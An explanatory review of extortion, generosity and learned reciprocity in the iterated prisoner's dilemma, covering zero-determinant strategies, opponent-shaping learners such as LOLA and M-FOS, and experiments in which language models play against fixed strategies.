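Extortion may also work better when its terms are visible. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* studies an asymmetric game in which mutual cooperation gives Player 1 the most it can hope for, while Player 2 can try for more. By choosing how often to cooperate, Player 2 in effect offers Player 1 a share of the gains, as in an ultimatum game. Extortionate players whose offers were not too low got more cooperation when Player 1 could see the chosen probability rather than only the resulting moves. In the 2014 experiment, subjects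 had to work out the terms from the program's moves.

### Making a fair offer the extortioner's best choice

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, asked which fixed strategies would give a payoff-maximizing extortioner a reason to be fair. They call a strategy *unbending* if two conditions hold against every extortionate ZD strategy with χ above 1:

- Neither player's payoff depends on the scale factor φ.
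- The extortioner's payoff falls as χ rises, so ds_X/dχ is negative.

Under the second condition, an extortioner earns more by demanding less, so if it adjusts χ to raise its own payoff, it keeps lowering χ towards 1, where both players' payoffs are equal. The first condition prevents the extortioner from raising its payoff by changing φ instead.

The generous ZD strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) is an example. A player Y who uses it enforces 3 − s_Y = 2(3 − s_X), while the extortioner X enforces s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1). Solving the two equations gives

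s_X = 2 + 1/(2χ − 1).

At χ = 3, X earns 2.20 and Y earns 1.40. If X lowers χ to 1.5, X earns 2.50 and Y earns 2.00. As χ approaches 1, both payoffs approach 3. A larger χ gives X a larger share of the surplus, but Y's responses shrink the surplus so much that X earns less.

The next table shows what an extortioner earns against several fixed strategies under the standard payoffs. The trained strategy is the memory-one strategy (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12) that came tenth in the tournament of 176.

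| Partner's strategy | Extortioner's payoff at χ = 1.5 | At χ = 3 | At χ = 5 | Unbending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.31 | 3.73 | 3.94 | No |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.15 | 2.36 | 2.47 | No |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Limiting case |
| Generous ZD, χ = 2 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 2.11 | Yes |
| Trained strategy | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.86 | Yes |

Tit-for-tat punishes every demand for more than an equal split with the same severity. An extortioner that slightly lowers its extortion factor χ therefore does no better, and has nothing to guide it towards fairness. A forgiving player rewards each step towards fairness, so some generosity helps teach an extortioner to be fair.

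Chen and Fu list win-stay, lose-shift as unbending, but only in games where T + S is less than 2P. That condition excludes the standard payoffs and every donation game. In the excluded games, an extortioner gains by demanding more from a win-stay, lose-shift player.

GTFT qualifies in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 when 0 < q < 2/3, because it is then a generous ZD strategy. With the standard payoffs, it fails the condition on φ. For example, at q = 1/3 and χ = 3, the extortioner earns 2.68 with φ = 1/13 but about 2.59 with φ = 1/130. But no opponent can earn more than 3 against GTFT when q is at most 1/3, so an extortioner cannot do better than an equal split.

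### Who has to give way?

While χ stays at 3, a partner who plays the generous strategy from the worked example earns 1.40 per round instead of the 1.91 it would get by giving in. If the extortioner later switches to a fair split, the partner earns 3 per round from then on. Holding out earns more overall than giving in if the switch comes before about 68% of the game is over. If the extortioner never switches, the partner earns 0.51 less per round than it would by giving in.

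The argument for unbending strategies therefore holds only if the extortioner adapts and wants a high payoff for itself. The programs in the experiments did not adapt, and the players competing for a bonus had a reason to value their lead over the partner. An unbending strategy would have lowered both groups' payoffs in the game, but would not have changed the programs' behaviour and might not have changed the players'.

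Even an extortioner that adapts may not become fair if it can also switch to plain defection. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* lets a learner use any reactive strategy in the donation game. In one example, with b = 3 and c = 1, the learner faces the unbending strategy (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4). If the learner always defects, it earns 1.29 per round and the unbending player loses 0.43. Mutual cooperation would give the learner 2, but its payoff dips slightly when it starts to return cooperation, and begins to rise only once it does so more than a fifth of the time. A learner that changes its strategy in small steps may therefore keep defecting. Lowering the last number from 1/4 to 1/6 or less removes this dip, because the unbending player then gives less to a constant defector.

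An unbending player is also not always fair, because it can resist extortion and still exploit a learner. Chen and Fu's definition includes every ZD strategy whose upward-sloping line crosses the equal-payoff diagonal above P, even if it crosses below R. In the same donation game, the reactive strategy with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 is unbending. A learner earns the most by cooperating fully with it, but the learner then gets 1.4 and the unbending player gets 2.2.

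Chen and Fu also let the two players adapt at different speeds. If the player holding out adapts much faster than the extortioner, the outcome approaches the one Press and Dyson described, in which that player gives in. Each player therefore gains from adjusting more slowly, as the slowly evolving hosts did against their microbes. Chen and Fu report that an unbending player can still bring about fairness when it learns quickly, if it keeps some of its unbending features. In one version of their model, it can adjust how often it forgives but must always cooperate after mutual cooperation and always defect after exploiting a cooperator. These fixed rules guarantee part of the commitment that a real player would have to maintain.

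A player that also has other partners may not need to change the extortioner's behaviour, because extortioners do badly against each other. Chen and Fu calculate that selection favours the trained strategy over an extortioner with χ = 2 in any population of three or more.

*Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) finds a similar benefit when players are spread out in space and the trained strategy is mixed with extortioners and unconditional cooperators. As χ rises, the trained strategy's long-term share of the population hardly changes, and it limits the harm extortion does to cooperation.

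## Can two learning agents arrive at reciprocity by themselves?

Two naive learners usually end up in mutual defection. Each adapts to its partner's current strategy, so it has no reason to cooperate with a partner that does not yet reciprocate.

### Why selfish learning stops short of reciprocity

Suppose two agents, X and Y, play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and each adjusts a reactive strategy in small steps that raise its own payoff. Cooperating raises X's payoff only if b(p − q) > c, where p and q are Y's probabilities of cooperating after X cooperates and after X defects. X therefore learns to cooperate more if Y's p − q is above 1/3, and less if it is below.

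This condition does not depend on X's own p − q. Reciprocating would benefit X by teaching Y to cooperate, but a naive learner treats Y as fixed and so does not account for that benefit.

We can follow the learning exactly if both players start with the same p and q. X's p matters only after Y cooperates, and its q only after Y defects, so the pressure on each number is proportional to how often it applies. In the long run, two identical reactive players cooperate and defect in the ratio q : (1 − p). Small steps in that ratio leave

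(1 − p)² + q²

unchanged. This is the squared distance from tit-for-tat, which has p = 1 and q = 0. The two players can become more or less cooperative, but they never get any closer to tit-for-tat.

Suppose both players begin by choosing each move with a coin toss, so that p = q = 1/2. Both probabilities fall until q reaches 0 and p is about 0.29, and from then on both players always defect. A player who cooperated would give up 1 and get back 3p, or about 0.88, which is slightly less than it gave up.

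If p and q start at random values, 65% of pairs end in complete defection and about 20% become GTFT players who cooperate fully. The remaining pairs stall at partial cooperation, which breaks down if their strategies differ even slightly. The share of pairs that end in complete defection is 80% when b is twice c and falls to 45% when b is six times c.

Simulations with memory-one strategies produce similar results. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) simulated two naive learners that started from random strategies and updated them 100 times. Adding 2 to each payoff in the paper's game turns it into a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, where mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each player 0. On that scale, the naive learners averaged 0.02.

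### Q-learners that settle on win-stay, lose-shift

Q-learners can escape if they start with high enough expectations. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* traces how this happens when two players remember one round and share a single table of Q-values. Suppose that b = 3, c = 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the relevant values start as follows:

| Last round | Q of cooperating | Q of defecting |
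|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 15 | 16 |
| Mutual defection | 5 | 8 |

Defecting has the higher value in both rows, so the players begin by defecting. Each round of mutual defection gives a reward of 0 and slightly lowers the value of defecting again, which starts at 8. With a learning rate of 0.1, it drops below 5, the value of cooperating, after about 47 rounds, and the players cooperate. They then defect once more, because after mutual cooperation defecting has a value of 16 and cooperating 15. The reward for this is so poor that the 16 falls to about 14.95, and from then on they cooperate after mutual cooperation or mutual defection. They would still defect after any round in which only one of them had cooperated, so they have learned win-stay, lose-shift.

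The starting values have to be in the right range. If the starting value of 5 were instead below 0, the players would never try cooperating. If the starting value of 15 were instead below about 9.5, they could keep alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

The proof also covers players who explore, if the learning and exploration rates are small. In simulations with a 20% exploration rate, no pair learned to cooperate. Neural-network Q-learners also learned win-stay, lose-shift after first training against a partner that moved at random.

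The shared table makes cooperation much easier to discover because both players look up the same entry. Without exploration, they always make the same move, so neither cooperates while the other defects. The study cites simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn in which players with separate tables still cooperated most of the time. Those players kept switching strategies but used win-stay, lose-shift more than any other.

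Zheng and colleagues describe similar results for two Q-learners in a game where a cooperator gives up 0.2 and the other player gains 1.2. Cooperation was high when the learners kept most of their past experience (a low learning rate) and valued the future (a high discount factor). It was moderate when they kept their experience but gave little weight to the future, and otherwise they defected. Near the boundaries between these ranges of settings, one player often earned noticeably more than the other. The small sacrifice probably made cooperation easier. Sandholm and Crites's Q-learners had more trouble with each other than with tit-for-tat.

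None of these pairs settles on tit-for-tat, because a patient Q-learner's best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate after every outcome, even a defection. Among strategies that always make the same move after the same outcome, only three are their own best reply in the way Q-learning requires: always defect, Grim, and win-stay, lose-shift.

### Learning rules that also weigh fairness

A learner can also reach reciprocity if it pursues something besides its own payoff. McAvoy and colleagues modelled competition between learning rules, in which a rule spreads if its users earn more in the long run. They found that selfish learning is unstable in most classical two-player repeated games, and that selection favours rules that also take the partner's payoff into account.

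When the two payoffs are far apart, the fairness-minded learner tries to bring them closer. To do this, it has to cooperate less with a partner who defects than with one who cooperates. This increases its p − q, which selfish learning gives it no direct reason to do. Once its p − q exceeds c/b, a selfish partner learns to cooperate for its own benefit.

A selfish learner can earn at least as much as its fairness-minded partner. Selfish learners lose ground because they earn little from each other, as extortioners do in a population whose members copy successful strategies. The fairness-minded learner's advantage also depends on counting payoffs over the long run, since it may earn less than its partner while the partner is still learning.

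### Anticipating the other player's next step

Opponent shaping lets a selfish learner account for the benefit of influencing what its opponent learns, which naive learning leaves out. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed an early and influential method, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA).

Let θ_X and θ_Y stand for the numbers that define the two strategies, and V_X and V_Y for the resulting long-run payoffs. The gradient ∇_X lists how fast a payoff changes with each of X's numbers. A naive learner holds Y's strategy fixed and updates its own by

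θ_X ← θ_X + α∇_X V_X(θ_X, θ_Y),

where α sets the size of the step. A LOLA learner assumes that Y is about to take a naive step of its own,

Δθ_Y = η∇_Y V_Y(θ_X, θ_Y),

and raises the payoff it would get after that step:

θ_X ← θ_X + α∇_X V_X(θ_X, θ_Y + Δθ_Y).

Since Δθ_Y depends on θ_X, the update includes an extra term, the effect of X's strategy on Y's next step times the effect of that step on X's payoff.

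A small example with b = 3 and c = 1 shows how the term leads to reciprocity. Let Y cooperate at a fixed rate y, whatever X does. Y's payoff is 3q + [3(p − q) − 1]y, so its next step is

Δy = η[3(p − q) − 1].

X can make this step more cooperative by raising p or lowering q. If p, q and y all start at 1/2, the two kinds of learner change their strategies in these directions:

| | Gradient for p | Gradient for q |
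|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| LOLA with η = 0.1 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

The naive learner becomes less cooperative after either move, while the LOLA learner moves towards tit-for-tat if its anticipation is strong enough. If η is below 0.05, p falls too.

LOLA was one of the first learning methods to arrive at tit-for-tat when playing against itself, but Lu and colleagues describe several limitations. It requires access to the opponent's learning rule and payoffs. Its update depends on second derivatives, which are hard to estimate from actual play. It also looks only a step or so ahead, and it treats the opponent as naive even when playing another LOLA learner.

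The last assumption can be disastrous in other games. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each does best by going straight while the other swerves. A LOLA learner tends to go straight so that its opponent will learn to swerve. Two LOLA learners scored about −86 on average in a version where a crash gives each player −100.

### Shaping an opponent over many updates

Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), the method that Lu and colleagues propose, treats the opponent's entire course of learning as one long game. Each turn of this larger game has three parts:

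1. M-FOS looks at the strategies that both players just used and chooses its next one.
2. The players play a full repeated prisoner's dilemma with their current strategies.
3. The opponent updates its strategy, and the next turn begins.

M-FOS learns by trial and error to maximize its total payoff over 100 turns, so it can accept a loss now if this changes the opponent in a way that is profitable later. It does not need to know the opponent's learning rule or payoffs.

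The table scales the results so that mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1. In a donation game, the payoffs determine how often each player cooperated, so the last two columns can be calculated from the two before them.

| Players A and B | A's payoff | B's payoff | A cooperates | B cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2% | 2% |
| LOLA and naive | 0.70 | 0.48 | 55% | 63% |
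| LOLA and LOLA | 0.91 | 0.91 | 91% | 91% |
| M-FOS and naive | 1.49 | −0.14 | 40% | 95% |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 | 36% | 82% |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 | 99% | 99% |

M-FOS exploited the naive learner more severely than a ZD extortioner could. An opponent can always get at least 0 from an extortioner by defecting, but the naive learner ended up with less than that. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner became cooperative, then alternated between an extortion-like strategy and defection. The naive learner changed its strategy too slowly to protect itself, and each extortion-like phase made it more cooperative again.

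M-FOS came closer to ZD extortion when Lu and colleagues let the opponent see M-FOS's next strategy in advance and play a nearly optimal reply, so that M-FOS could no longer exploit the opponent's slowness. M-FOS earned 1.29, and the two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS. An exact extortioner with χ = 3 would also earn 1.29 from a partner who always cooperated, and the partner would get 0.43.

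M-FOS's victory over LOLA is less certain because it depended on the optimization method. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two methods and reported the better result for each opponent. An evolutionary search found the exploitative strategy, but a form of policy gradient produced near-complete cooperation, with payoffs of 0.97 for M-FOS and 0.98 for LOLA.

Two M-FOS learners mostly arrived at tit-for-tat, but they needed a training schedule in which each began by playing only naive learners and gradually met the other M-FOS learner more often. Lu and colleagues introduced the schedule because selfish learning between two M-FOS agents is unstable and depends heavily on where it starts.

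M-FOS also worked in the Coin Game, the grid game with red and blue coins, where it could not see its opponent's strategy directly. When it played a naive learner, M-FOS scored 44.3 and the naive learner scored −24.6. When two M-FOS learners played each other, each scored 20.6. Researchers have since developed other shaping methods, such as Advantage Alignment, and tried shaping with language models.

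### From mutual extortion to cooperation

It is not obvious why agents that learn to exploit naive learners should cooperate with each other. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derived an explanation from the repeated prisoner's dilemma:

1. A learning-aware agent does best against a naive learner by extorting it, which requires making it more cooperative.
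2. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other to become more cooperative.
3. Training therefore needs both kinds of partner. Naive learners provide the incentive to extort instead of simply defecting, and learning-aware partners turn extortion into cooperation.

Their learning method needs no second derivatives, and it allows for opponents who also learn from noisy experience. But the account still divides the players into fast naive learners and slower agents who watch them learn.

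*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes this division. Its agents are small recurrent neural networks that read the whole history of a game before each move. Such a network can adapt to its partner during a game without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Training changes the weights slowly, over many games. The same agent can therefore learn fast within a game and slowly shape other fast learners across games.

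Each game lasted 100 rounds, with b = 2 and c = 1. An agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one player with random probabilities of cooperating on the first move and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. It did not know which kind of partner it faced. If these random players had been reactive, with p and q drawn uniformly, cooperation would have been worthwhile with only one in eight of them, so an agent had to find out how its partner responded to do well.

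Weis and colleagues trained agents with either advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy gradient method, or predictive policy improvement (PPI), which trains a network to predict how games will continue. Before each move, a PPI agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice towards the move with the better expected payoff. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. These results are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds.

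To find out why, the researchers trained the stages separately and then ran two ablations, experiments that remove one part of the set-up:

| Who learned | Partners in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Random memory-one players | It learned to find a best response during the game |
| A new agent | The first agent, with its weights frozen | It learned to extort the first agent |
| Two of these extortioners | Each other | Both became more cooperative |
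| Agents told who their partner was | Learning agents and random players | Mutual defection |
| Agents without random partners | Other learning agents only | Mutual defection |

In the third row, cooperation increased on both timescales. During a game, each extortioner led the other to cooperate more, and the weight updates then made this increase permanent.

The ablation that revealed the partner's identity is the more informative one. Its agents met the same random players but still learned to defect, as naive learners do, so meeting a variety of partners was not enough. They could use one policy for random players and another for learning agents, so they did not need to work out a partner's behavior during the game. Without this in-context adaptation, other agents had nothing to shape. In the ablation without random partners, agents also had no reason to develop the adaptation.

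Weis and colleagues also examined games from early in the mixed group's training. Agents tried to extort each other in the early rounds, then cooperated more. The agents mostly defected if their partner turned out to be a random player that did not behave like tit-for-tat.

The evidence for the separate stages is stronger for PPI than for A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The mixed group did not collapse this way, perhaps because its random players kept rewarding agents for adapting.

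### Is this extortion in the zero-determinant sense?

A ZD extortioner enforces its payoff relation against every opponent, as Dimou and McAvoy's definition requires. Weis and colleagues show only that an agent took the larger share from the opponent it had trained against. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 per round, less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25, but its irregular behaviour suggested a complicated strategy tailored to its opponent. To establish ZD extortion, the researchers would have to freeze the extortioner's strategy, play it against many different opponents and check whether all the payoffs fell on one line.

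However, exact ZD strategies do reproduce the step from mutual extortion to cooperation. In Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen's model, a player with χ = 3 gains a quarter of any increase in its own κ, the payoff it gets against a copy of itself. Two selfish learners that start as extortioners would therefore both raise κ from 0, the payoff for mutual defection, to 1, where they cooperate fully.

This argument assumes that each player keeps χ at 3. Neural networks have no such constraint, so they can also move off the line towards plain defection, as some of the A2C pairs may have done. The ZD result makes the explanation plausible but does not guarantee that mutual extortion will end in cooperation.

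### Would the cooperation survive mistakes and new partners?

Weis and colleagues' experiments did not include implementation or perception errors. A mistaken defection could mislead an agent that has to infer what kind of partner it has. Suppose that half of all partners play randomly drawn strategies and the other half always cooperate, except that they defect by mistake 1% of the time. If a partner defects after five rounds of mutual cooperation, the probability that its strategy was randomly drawn is about 64%. If it defects after 50 such rounds, the probability is about 3%.

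An ideal observer should therefore overlook a late defection more readily than an early one. An agent that had never seen a cooperative partner make a mistake might not overlook either. The agents' choices were partly random, so they probably saw each other make some stray defections during training, but we can't infer from this how they would handle a steady rate of errors. Adding errors to the training games would give them a reason to learn forgiveness.

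Agents from separate training runs might fail to cooperate with each other. They might have learned different ways of starting cooperation, and each could mistake the other for a random player. Weis and colleagues do not report games between such agents.

The adaptation that makes cooperation possible may also make the agents easy to exploit. An agent that finds the best response to any fixed memory-one player should give in to a ZD extortioner, as a naive learner does. To resist, it would have to give up payoff in the current game, and training against random players who never change strategy gives it no reason to do so.

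## How do language models respond to generous and extortionate partners?

Unlike the recurrent networks in the previous experiments, off-the-shelf language models have not been trained with rewards to play the repeated game. They adapt to a partner only through the record of earlier rounds in the prompt. Some retaliate almost as strictly as tit-for-tat, while others hardly distinguish a generous partner from an extortionate one. Changing only the layout of the prompt can also shift the same model from near-total cooperation to frequent defection.

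### Four zero-determinant partners

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) paired five open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters with the four ZD programs that Hilbe and colleagues had used with human subjects. Two of the programs are extortionate and two are generous, with χ = 1.5 or χ = 3. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program, with the standard payoffs. The prompt included the exact number of rounds, all earlier moves and an instruction to maximize the model's total score, but no description of the partner's strategy.

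Two of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, and the other three were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The table gives two scores for each model. The first is its cooperation rate with generous programs minus its rate with extortionate ones. The second is its cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after it cooperated and the program defected.

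| Model | Type | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after being exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

The reasoning models averaged +0.29 on the first score, and the instruction-tuned models averaged −0.03. With so few models, these averages are weak evidence about the two types in general, and Olmo behaved more like the instruction-tuned models than like the other two reasoning models.

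A strict tit-for-tat player would score about 0.89, because it would always cooperate with the generous programs but would cooperate with the extortionate ones in only about 11% of rounds, before both sides settled into defection. Hilbe and colleagues' human subjects, who played 60 rounds without knowing how many there would be, scored 0.34.

A player who cared only about its own payoff would score close to zero, because cooperating until near the end is the best reply to all four programs. A low score can therefore mean that a model ignores its partner, or that it gives in to extortion because doing so earns more points. Jung and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models as passively compliant and vulnerable to exploitation. But against the stronger extortioner, always cooperating earns an average of about 1.83 points a round over 30 rounds, compared with 1 for always defecting. The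 reasoning models' games with extortioners mostly ended near mutual defection, so these models lost points by resisting, as the human subjects had.

The instruction-tuned models could use a partner's record when the prompt summarized it. In separate one-round games, the prompt showed a stranger's recent moves and a score calculated from them. The instruction-tuned models cooperated 37 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the difference for the reasoning models was 53 points.

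### Do the models forgive a defection?

Qwen3-8B's drop of 0.93 means it cooperated at most 7% of the time after a program had exploited it. A GTFT player with q = 1/3 would have a drop of 0.67, so Qwen3-8B was closer to tit-for-tat than to GTFT. Llama cooperated more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, which no reciprocal strategy would do.

These figures do not show how a model responds to one defection after a long period of cooperation. A generous program defects only in the round after the model has defected, so when it defects against a cooperating model, it is retaliating for the previous round. An extortionate program also defects repeatedly without provocation. The second score does not distinguish retaliation from unprovoked defection. It also averages over the whole game, so it could miss a change in how a model responds. A model that reads the full record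 could forgive a first defection and punish a fifth.

Since the generous programs never defect first, any breakdown of cooperation with them begins with the model. Qwen3-8B's written reasoning suggests why it defected. In one round, it let p be the probability that the partner cooperates and compared an expected payoff of 3p for cooperating with 4p + 1 for defecting, which is higher for every p. In a later round, it estimated p at 0.5 from the record and again chose to defect, for an expected 3 points instead of 1.5. The arithmetic is right for a single round, but it leaves out the effect of the model's move on the partner's later moves, which no-regret learners also ignore.

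Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, reminding the model that the best move for a single round may not lead to the highest total score. The difference between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones rose from +0.53 to +0.80. With the reminder, it kept cooperating with generous programs throughout the game, but its cooperation with extortionate programs collapsed quickly with or without it. Reciprocity describes this behaviour better than score maximization, which would have required cooperating with extortionate programs too.

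The reminder barely affected Llama, whose difference went from −0.12 to −0.10. Jung and colleagues report it for only these two models, so it may not work on other reasoning models.

### Generosity by instruction

Researchers can also prompt a model directly to be generous. In another part of SODE, Jung and colleagues formed groups of five agents that all ran on the same model. They told some agents to cooperate by default, treat occasional defections as mistakes, and answer a defection with a brief retaliation before trying to restore cooperation. These instructions roughly describe generous tit-for-tat. Each agent played ten-round matches against every other agent in its group without knowing which one it was facing.

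The researchers compared the uninstructed agents in groups with two forgiving members and in groups with none:

| Model | Change in uninstructed agents' cooperation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +11.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −11.5 |

Forgiving partners increased cooperation most in the two models that had best distinguished generous programs from extortionate ones. Gemma and Llama cooperated less when some of their partners were more forgiving, which is hard to reconcile with describing them as passively compliant.

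The instructed agents did not cooperate unconditionally. In all five models, they cooperated less in the mixed groups than in groups where everyone had the forgiving instruction. The drop ranged from 3.5 points for Qwen3-8B to 23.5 for Gemma.

### A partner that copies the last move

Tit-for-tat is the simplest test of whether a model can sustain cooperation, because a player can keep a tit-for-tat partner cooperating just by cooperating. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, ran this test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model played 50 games against each of five fixed opponents, with the standard payoffs. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but they told the model only that there was a 70% chance of another round, and they showed it at most the last ten rounds.

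The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it to identify the opponent's strategy and choose a move. From the probabilities of its possible answers, they could follow how its choice changed as it reasoned:

| Opponent | Best move | Probability of best move before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | Defect | 34% | 94% |
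| Random | Defect | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | Cooperate, but defect once Grim has begun to retaliate | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning appears to help against every opponent except tit-for-tat, but a general shift towards defection would account for much of the improvement. If we convert the figures into probabilities of defecting, the model starts at about 30% against tit-for-tat and the three opponents that ignore its moves. After reasoning, it defects 65% of the time against tit-for-tat and at least 83% of the time against the others. The model did learn to recognise an unconditional cooperator, which it identified correctly 88% of the time after reasoning, up from 2%. It identified tit-for-tat only about half the time, with or without reasoning.

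Defecting against tit-for-tat was a mistake that lost the model points. With a 70% chance of another round, steady cooperation is worth 3 points per round and constant defection is worth 2.2. Even after defecting, the model would do better to return to cooperation, which is worth 2.1 points per round from then on, than to keep defecting, which is worth 1.

Cooperation did not generally return. The model's average probability of defecting against tit-for-tat rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so the model had started the defection, and a single cooperative move would have led tit-for-tat to cooperate in the next round. Instead, as mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly misidentified tit-for-tat as a constant defector. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong identification, it had reached the correct one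 earlier in the same chain of reasoning.

In one such round, the model considered tit-for-tat early on, then considered that its partner might be trying to punish or exploit it, and defected. Tirapongprasert and colleagues examined the model's internal activations and found words related to exploitation about 600 tokens (words or word fragments) before exploitation came up in the written reasoning.

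Part of the problem was that the prompt covered only the last ten rounds. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks the same as constant defection. A GTFT player with q = 1/3 would usually cooperate at least once in that span, since the chance that it forgives none of ten defections is about 2%. But its forgiveness could make it look random, and this model usually defected against the random player. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not test a generous partner. Their results also do not show whether a model cooperates again after an unprovoked defection, because tit-for-tat defected only in retaliation.

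### The same instructions in a different layout

The models in these experiments are small. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial models against tit-for-tat, as part of a study of how much their behaviour depends on the prompt. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 played ten-round games with the standard payoffs. Each model played against a copy of itself and against four fixed opponents: tit-for-tat, a random player, an unconditional cooperator and a constant defector. Each condition had 30 games.

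Every prompt included a persona, a short description of the model's role, with instructions to maximize its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in its opponent's behaviour and stay competitive. Ye and colleagues wrote this persona as plain prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, using nearly the same words. They also described the game in standard terms, moral language or the language of risk, and presented the record of earlier rounds as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

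The table shows how much these changes moved cooperation rates, in percentage points. The rows for fixed opponents give the average size of the change across all four opponents, ignoring direction.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona from prose to list, against a copy | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona from prose to table, against a copy | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
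| Persona from prose to list, against fixed opponents | 27.1 | 31.5 | 7.0 | 10.1 |
| Persona from prose to table, against fixed opponents | 58.9 | 42.9 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Largest effect of wording, against a copy | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Largest effect of memory format, against a copy | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated with a copy of itself in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was written in prose and 23.0% when it was written as a list. Wording had a smaller effect, which for Gemini could be due to chance. Memory format had a statistically significant effect only for GPT-5.2.

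Playing against a copy can enlarge a small difference in behaviour, because one player's extra defections provoke the other's. This seems to have happened with every model except DeepSeek-V3.2 when the format changed from prose to a list. But changing from prose to a table had almost no effect when GPT-5.2 played its copy, and a very large effect when it played the fixed opponents.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, helps explain that contrast. Against an unconditional cooperator, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose persona. A player facing this opponent earns 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so with the prose persona GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in every round, and with the table it must have defected in every round. With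 the table, it therefore fully exploited a partner that never retaliated, although it cooperated almost perfectly with its copy.

### The same game in different units

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the game unchanged. The limit on safe generosity depends only on ratios between payoff differences, so it stays the same, and so does every best reply. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether language models also behave the same way. Five commercial models each played ten-round games against a copy of themselves at ten payoff scales, from one hundredth of the original payoffs to a thousand times as much. The prompts presented the payoffs as penalties to minimise and came in five languages. Over all 10,000 games, cooperation varied with scale as follows:

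| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The models did not all move in the same direction. Grok and GPT cooperated more at larger scales, while Qwen cooperated slightly less.

Each prompt also told the model that it was either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told that they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told that they were cooperative, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told that they were selfish. Han and colleagues do not establish the cause. The prompt labelled the moves only as Option A and Option B, so a model had to work out from the penalties which option was cooperative. Some of the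 odd results may have occurred because the models misunderstood the game.

### When is a model generous?

A high overall cooperation rate does not show that a model is generous, because pairs of tit-for-tat players, Grim players or unconditional cooperators can all cooperate in every round. An observer can tell these strategies apart only after a player defects. GPT-5.2's 97% cooperation rate with its copy under the table persona, for example, did not indicate how it would treat an unconditional cooperator.

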